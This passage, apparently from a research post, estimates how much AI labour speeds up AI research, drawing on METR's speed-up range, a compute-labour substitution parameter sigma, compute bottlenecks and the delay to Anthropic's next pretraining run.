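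Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks a roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but not compute bottlenecks that appear later, which he has always found more plausible. The speed-up also leaves open whether algorithmic progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, because some methods help only at larger scale.

Even the case against a σ near zero depends on uncertain inputs. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, algorithms would be improving about 1.5 times as fast. With 12 times the labour, that implies a σ of just under 0.4 and a ceiling barely above the current speed. The table also assumes that research compute has stayed on its old trend. If it has reached three times that level, research could go three times as fast even with σ at zero, provided AI supplied enough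 labour to use the extra chips. Year-by-year figures for Anthropic's research compute would help to decide between these possibilities, but the company has not published them.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is a small natural test. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the recent pace without a new run, pretraining runs could not be the binding constraint in the short term. But dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year, or only about 3.3 points in six weeks, and two versions of what seems to be the same Anthropic model already differ by about 1.6 points. A six-month delay would be a much better test.
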